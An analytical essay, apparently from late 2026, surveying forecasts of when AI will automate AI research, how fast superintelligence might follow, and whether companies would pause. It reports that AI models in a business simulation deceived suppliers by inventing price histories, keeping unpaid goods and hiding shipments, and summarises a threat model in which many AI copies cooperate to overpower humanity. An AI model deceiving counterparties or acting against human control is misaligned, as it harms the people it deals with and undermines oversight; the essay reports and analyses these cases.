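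*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added a method with a clearer endpoint, based on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an AC. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, would give November 2027.

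The August update also changed the forecast of the transition. It added the time a company must spend training a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also set a six-month minimum for going from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in one simulation in four, to allow for steps that the model might have missed. Halstead limited the length of many simulated transitions to reflect automation of chip research, and considered transitions of more than five years quite unlikely after accounting for that automation.

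In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of this, Lifland slightly raised the estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, which points towards a faster transition. Tasks with checkable answers are probably the easiest part of research taste for AI to learn, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AI can choose a research programme.

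### The November 2026 update

Three months later, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled changed the forecasts more than either of these revisions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

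They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index on research speed | July or December 2027 |
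| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line forecast of research taste is the most informative of these because it doesn't assume that progress will accelerate further. If the recent pace continues, AI systems would reach the level of the best human researchers by about the end of 2027. But the forecast assumes that taste has been rising along with general ability, and the tests described earlier give conflicting results on that.

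The February date is the least convincing. It comes from a small and unusual fraction of the simulations. In the typical simulation in that group, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the experience of METR's staff, who found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed were useful. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast date moved later. They could not firmly establish why the model had been so wrong about November, and a model that was wrong about the present may also be wrong about the months ahead.

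The methods also rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. If extra chips caused half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli's analysis suggests, AI sped up the company's progress by a factor of only about 1.4. That would push several of the forecast dates later at once.

The update is mainly about when a SAR will arrive, but it also has implications for how long the transition would take. No SAR existed in November 2026, and a TED-AI would also have to be at least as good as the best AI researchers. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, the gap between the two must therefore be less than about 14 months. A 35–65% chance of TED-AI by then implies at least the same chance of a gap this short.

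### Forecasts based on argument

Other forecasters rely more on argument than on simulation. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, had long argued that AI would transform the world gradually. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling them. By the same reasoning as for TED-AI, this implies at least a one-in-three chance of a gap shorter than a year.

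The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow soon after, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

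Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics point out that these systems prove statements without inventing new fields or asking deep questions. Patel replies that AI companies need such inventions less than mathematicians do, because a company mainly wants a training recipe that works and can find one by patiently trying combinations of known ideas. A researcher friend of Patel's argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

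This is a good reason to expect AI to make useful discoveries in AI research without much research taste. It is weaker evidence about speed, because testing a training recipe takes far more computing power and time than checking a formal proof by computer. A system that solves hard mathematical problems in days could still have to wait months to learn whether its best idea works at full scale.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded in November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data could improve themselves by many factors of ten before progress faded. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to come first,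 and thinks that problems such as AI's need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. But if there is no slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Like the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to systems that outperform people at everything.

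### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, attributes this breadth to several doubts. AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but nobody knows how many more abilities it needs. Companies have increased computing power partly by spending more and diverting existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where AI systems can practise against automatic checks. There is no such check for running a café, so an AI might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones before it learned to run one at a profit.

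Ord also doubts that the transition would be fast once AI could do everything human researchers do. Growing complexity or fundamental limits might make progress level off, and Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely. A superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience to run a company. Ord estimates that it would take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Pooling experience across copies could shorten that, but the copies would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

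The interview took place four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Millennium Prize result makes Ord's doubts about AI's creativity look weaker than they did in July, but the uncertainty about jobs without quick feedback remains. Evidence of faster AI research doesn't show how many abilities AI still lacks.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is one of the few forecasters to give odds for the length of the gap. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he measures it from human-level general AI to AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, 50% for less than ten and 75% for less than 50. His endpoint is much more demanding than displacing human researchers, who could lose their advantage years earlier.

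### What experts and superforecasters expected in 2025

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting competitions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that the experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the superforecasters 8%. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

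The survey also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain abilities. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18% but left the experts' almost unchanged, at 20.5%. But the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts evidently thought that AI could do well on month-long projects and still be far from able to replace researchers.

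METR calls the results only suggestive because the groups were tiny and their members' estimates sometimes differed by factors of hundreds or more. Some participants may also have understood effective compute differently. Anthropic's apparent doubling since then makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than either group thought, but METR's measurement covers one company's benchmark scores and has a wide margin of error.

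### Separating the start from the gap

Only the first four rows below are forecasts of a transition that begins with advanced AI. The others count from the date of the forecast, so they include the time until AI reaches expert level as well as the time after it.

| Forecaster | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 months between median dates | Superhuman coder in March 2027; no growth in training compute |
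| Forethought | August 2025 | ASARA | Three years of AI progress | 60% within one year | No growth in compute; no pauses |
| Lifland | December 2025 | AC | Superintelligence | 30% within one year, 60% within three | Compute keeps growing |
| Alexander | Undated | Human-level general AI | AI able to produce a century of technology in a year | 50% within ten years | AI controls laboratories and factories |
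| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of forecast | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
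| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Date of forecast | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Ord | July 2026 | Date of forecast | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | None stated |
| Surveyed experts | 2025 | Date of forecast | Threefold acceleration | 20% before 2029 | None |
| Surveyed superforecasters | 2025 | Date of forecast | Threefold acceleration | 8% before 2029 | None |

Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree only slightly, mainly about when a SAR will arrive. They expect much the same thing to happen after that. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the gap that follows, so the arrival of a SAR would not settle their argument. Ord differs from the shorter forecasts on both the arrival date and the gap, and expects a further delay before a superintelligent system could do senior jobs in the wider economy.

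Forecasts of the start and the gap both depend on how much AI helps researchers, so a single piece of evidence, such as METR's report, can shift both forecasts even though it doesn't directly measure the start or the gap.

### The record of revisions

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Cotra's 2020 forecast and Davidson's 2023 framework were nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. According to a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the true rate was about 200%, so both forecasts put powerful AI too late. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

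*AI 2027*, by contrast, was too fast, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast rather than the team's median forecast, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that AI had improved only somewhat faster than its historical rate that year. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours.

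In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the *AI 2027* scenario's numerical predictions in February and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Later data raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the estimates ran from 70% to 90%, depending on how the forecasters combined them.

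The predictions differ widely in accuracy, which a single percentage does not show. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts noted that in the February assessment, AI's help to researchers was only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue was 80%. A reply pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Help to researchers matters far more than revenue for the length of the transition. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that this help was about five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful in under a year, or one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

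Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August 2026, he gave an even chance of a SAR, a harder milestone, before 2029. By November, he had moved that date to 2027. Revisions this large suggest that the stated ranges were too narrow, and new evidence could move the dates by another year or more in either direction.

Another reason forecasters agreed in November is that they had read the same report in the same fortnight. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the culture of the leading AI companies and of San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and notes that the main risks people feared in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Missed predictions of harm are weak evidence about the speed of research, but they are a reason to give less weight to a sudden consensus. Mowshowitz thinks many people were instead correcting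 an earlier mistake, because the companies' own statements should have changed their minds months before.

All of these checks concern how soon AI reaches various abilities. Nobody has been able to check a forecast of the gap, because no company has yet built a SAR.

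## Would AI systems that lead in AI research also lead in strategy, science and industry?

Several of the shortest forecasts end with AI that beats people at nearly everything, although most of the evidence behind them comes from AI companies. These forecasts rely on the fifth premise of the argument, that AI systems better than any human organisation at improving AI will soon also be better than any at planning, negotiating, making discoveries and producing goods.

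A lead in AI research could spread to other fields in two ways. First, the reasoning and planning that make a system a good AI researcher could also make it a good chemist or negotiator. Second, AI systems that do AI research could build a system for each field, as people built AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million structures, in some ways matching millions of years of experimental work by researchers.

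If skill at AI research generalised directly to strategy, science and industry, AI systems would lead in those fields almost as soon as they led in AI research. Building a separate system for each field would take longer, because each one would need data and test results from its own field.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no smarter than people. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips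 and make themselves cheaper to run.

Karnofsky compares these AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. They could still hire human helpers, trade on financial markets and break into computer systems. Competition between AI companies would offer little protection if the companies' systems cooperated against people. Karnofsky assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument and leaves for later why it might happen.

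The argument makes a good case that a lead in strategy doesn't require genius, but it assumes that every copy already has broad skills, which is what the fifth premise is supposed to establish. Millions of copies that were excellent at AI research but poor at judging people would be much less formidable.

### A century of research in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument about science. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the paper estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models became ten times cheaper to run and companies had 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

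The paper calculates that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, allowing for ideas that get harder to find and for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Even its conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI research does not speed itself up, gives a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after AI matches human research effort.

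The required increase in effort depends heavily on how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.4, the low estimate, effort would have to rise roughly 150,000-fold, which is still well below ten million.

Slow experiments are a more serious problem. The paper allows for them by requiring ten times as much research effort. It argues that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. It adds that fast fields could make up for slow ones, so mathematics and computer science might supply a century's worth of progress overall even if medicine made none.

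The tenfold allowance is a guess, and extra thinking can't replace an experiment that has to run for a year. An average across fields is also a poor measure of displacement, because a century of progress in mathematics would not put any biologists out of work.

### The case for slow diffusion

The strongest opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

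Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand testing on real roads. Even careful testing can mislead. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting doctors' diagnoses.

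Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what organisations know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. AI might have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

They also think the usual comparison between AI and people is wrong, because people can use AI too. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that trained teams with simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as the available information allows, whereas in chess sheer calculation wins. They also argue that AI can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design, so they consider self-improving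 AI largely irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, partly because much of it is secret, so their essay is better evidence about hospitals and offices than about conflict between states, where a strategic lead could matter most.

### Replies and a joint statement

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology, and that better AI would improve human forecasters as well. But AI assistance helps people only while they still add something to the AI's answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people hardly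 do so in chess.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build it in a laboratory, because they think it would need a long period of real-world feedback. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The statement also quotes their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI starts to improve itself.

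The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether skills learned in AI research carry over directly to other fields. If a system trained on code, mathematics and AI experiments can quickly learn to run a hospital, much of the case for a slow transition fails.

Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that prediction already looks too cautious.

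### Mathematics before AI research

By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, but no system could yet do a top AI researcher's whole job. In October, OpenAI's AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

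These results show that AI can make major discoveries outside AI research, but not that AI research is the way to achieve them. AI reached the top of mathematics first, apparently because computers can check proofs easily. If that is the main reason, AI will take the lead sooner in fields with quicker and more reliable feedback. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

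### Biology and the time experiments take

Biology offers much slower feedback. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

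Even if the discovery was entirely Claude's, the agents did the part of biology that most resembles computing, which was searching data that other people had already collected. Finding out what the enzymes do will take laboratory work.

Suppose a biology project takes 24 months. Researchers spend 12 of them reading, planning, analysing results and writing. The other 12 go to six two-month rounds of experiments that must run one after another. If AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, that part takes about a week instead of 12 months.

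| What AI changes | Thinking | Laboratory | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1 |
| Thinking is 50 times as fast | 0.24 months | 12 months | 12.24 months | 2.0 times |
| Better planning also halves the number of rounds | 0.24 months | 6 months | 6.24 months | 3.8 times |
| One round is enough | 0.24 months | 2 months | 2.24 months | 10.7 times |

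Faster thinking alone can at most double the speed of the project, so most of the possible gain comes from needing fewer experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also emphasizes better experiments. But a tenfold speed-up would require almost perfect planning, and some experiments are worth running because nobody can predict the result. If the project produced a drug that then needed six years of trials, even the best case in the table would shorten the whole process only from eight years to a little over six.

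Slow experiments limit progress, but they do little to protect human scientists from being replaced, because a human team has to wait just as long for its cells to grow. If AI were better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a laboratory could replace its scientists with AI and keep only technicians, even if its discoveries came just twice as fast. AI could therefore displace biologists without a very rapid increase in new medicines.

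AI still has to learn to choose those experiments. Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, which gives AI systems 60 research projects from 11 sciences with different amounts of help. Scores fall steeply without a written procedure, even if the systems know the name of the method. We would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about tacit knowledge. Human scientists would presumably do worse without instructions too, so how the drop compares with theirs matters more than its size.

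### Forecasting world events

Strategy is harder to test than science because events can't be rerun with a different strategy. Forecasting tests one part of it, the ability to judge what is likely to happen. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Some people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

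In the same tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, a much worse result than the best ten bots achieved. Most of the other bots were weaker, so the result shows that adding worse forecasters can make a team worse. It doesn't show how 274 copies of the best bot would perform.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion from a separate test. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one of the questions meant to test judgment was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which has little to do with the decisions governments face. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer,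 but the objection is fair. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because people and bots competed over the same period.

These results have changed some minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close to doing so, partly because they can solve important open problems in mathematics (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

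Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and parity is consistent with that. The next year or two should test their prediction better. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots' scores should level off about where they are now.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters at about 70%. Daniel Reeves makes the opposing argument. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film earnings by only 3–6%. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches hard to predict. Using rough analogies with past improvements in forecasting and chess, he estimates that, for an event that does happen, the best possible AI would move a well-informed market's probability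 from 50% to between 54% and 62%.

A gain of that size would help a government or an investor, but it would not let anyone foresee the course of a war. A lead in strategy would have to come at least partly from other advantages, such as speed. An AI that was only as accurate as a superforecaster could examine thousands of possible plans in the time a human team takes to examine one.

Forecasting also shows how developers can build a system for a particular field. The leading system on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. On Alexander's rough scale, professional forecasters score 35, such systems about 30 and the best ordinary model about 20. AI researchers could presumably build similar systems for many other fields. But they would have to wait for events to show which version worked best, and ForecastBench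 lists a system on its main leaderboard only after 50 days.

### Bargaining and running a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests planning over a longer period. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, and has to find suppliers, bargain over prices and manage its stock. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of about $15,500. The leaderboard compares AI models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they do better than an experienced shopkeeper.

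Newer models don't always do better at running a business. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made about $9,200, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,200. This drop would be surprising if general ability carried over smoothly to business, though each model ran the business only a few times and the results varied.

All three newer models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to get better deals, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These tactics can raise a score in a simulation that ends after a year. A real business that used them would soon lose its suppliers and might end up in court, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do in real commerce.

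In late 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models could open websites, take payments and buy advertising, but they could not contact strangers to find customers. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little. One of the busier businesses listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

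The experiment is weak evidence that people are better at business, because most people's businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours and no human entrepreneurs worked under the same rules for comparison. It does show that the strongest public models of late 2026 could not quickly turn their technical ability into profit. A company with expert-level AI might try to get around slow diffusion by starting its own AI-run firms instead of waiting for cautious customers, but those firms would have to find customers too.

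### Factories, robots and weapons

Production depends even more on the physical world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will eventually set off an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots and human labour no longer limits growth. The paper argues that AI can solve the problem of controlling robots, and that mass production will make them cheap, as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. But it predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to build the first generations of robots.

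Kokotajlo agrees that the main obstacle after AGI would be physical, but in an interview with Rodriguez he forecasts that the economy would change rapidly to overcome it. Chan and colleagues are less certain. They note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation take time.

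Astral Codex Ten proposes measuring this delay for office work by the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The gap would probably be longer for factories, because a company can install software much faster than it can replace machinery. Public institutions may be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

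Some kinds of power require little manufacturing. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Cyberattacks need no factories, and they warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. AI could therefore give its owners a strategic lead years before it ran most laboratories or factories.

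## Would companies and governments let AI systems replace researchers at full speed?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median gaps between a superhuman coder and superintelligence add up to about ten months, so a six-month pause would make that transition 60% longer. Most forecasts of a short transition leave out pauses and estimate how fast AI could improve if nobody held it back. Governments need that estimate to decide whether to step in. During 2026, AI companies and the US government began holding AI progress back.

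The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. A pause after AI reaches expert level directly lengthens the gap between that point and the displacement of researchers. An earlier pause delays expert-level AI but could shorten the gap, if companies keep accumulating chips during the pause.

### From doing research to checking it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes in detail how AI takes over work inside a company. New employees at Anthropic usually carry out tasks specified by someone else. With experience, they receive a goal and design the method themselves, and the most senior people choose the goals. Claude has been moving through the same stages. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. It succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six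 months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

That leaves people to choose goals and judge results. To test Claude's choices, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This copy rated the suggestions of April's best model better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude would avoid some mistakes but give up many good decisions, so someone still has to know when to overrule it.

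Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its engineers now produce eight times as much code as they used to. If an engineer once spent one day a week reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight days a week. The engineer can read less carefully, leave code waiting or let AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer clearly helps, but the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that the reviewer would miss.

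Research is harder to check than code, because a wrong conclusion doesn't cause a crash the way a bug can. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can follow and to give people less time to follow them. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

If AI eventually does all the research, Anthropic expects people to work mostly on overseeing and verifying an AI-run "virtual lab". The research itself might then go faster without them, a stage Cotra calls supremacy. Until that stage, a company needs human researchers to make progress. Afterwards it would keep them to check the AI's work, accepting slower progress as a result.

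There is little public evidence on whether companies have started to replace researchers. Chan and colleagues say only that leading companies employ thousands of them. Tadepalli estimates that staff at these companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives no sign of displacement, but an annual average can't show whether hiring slowed once AI was writing most of the code. Hiring could also stay high long after AI does most of the work. Anthropic reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so another person with good judgment may be worth more than before. A fall in research staff would therefore probably be a late sign of displacement.

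### Why companies would keep going

Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effect on human oversight. Anthropic's plans are consistent with this. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that self-improving AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and he reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI.

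Automation also increases how far a company falls behind if it pauses. A company that stops for three months falls three months behind a rival improving at today's pace, but the equivalent of thirty months behind a rival whose research runs ten times as fast. The pressure to continue would therefore be strongest during the transition, when a pause would lengthen it most.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic needs its models to earn far more than they do now. It could still afford a short pause, since it had about $131 billion in hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation,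 must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty probably makes a costly pause easier to defend in court, but it doesn't require one.

Governments have reasons to want the technology as well as to fear it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, news reports in June 2026 said that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Such an order limits who can use a model, and a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has good reason to prefer this kind of limit to an order that slows research.

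### A threshold that doesn't require a stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a formal warning line for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in November that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to that. The second is observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the doubling refers to the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not to researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to double.

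On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the judgment.

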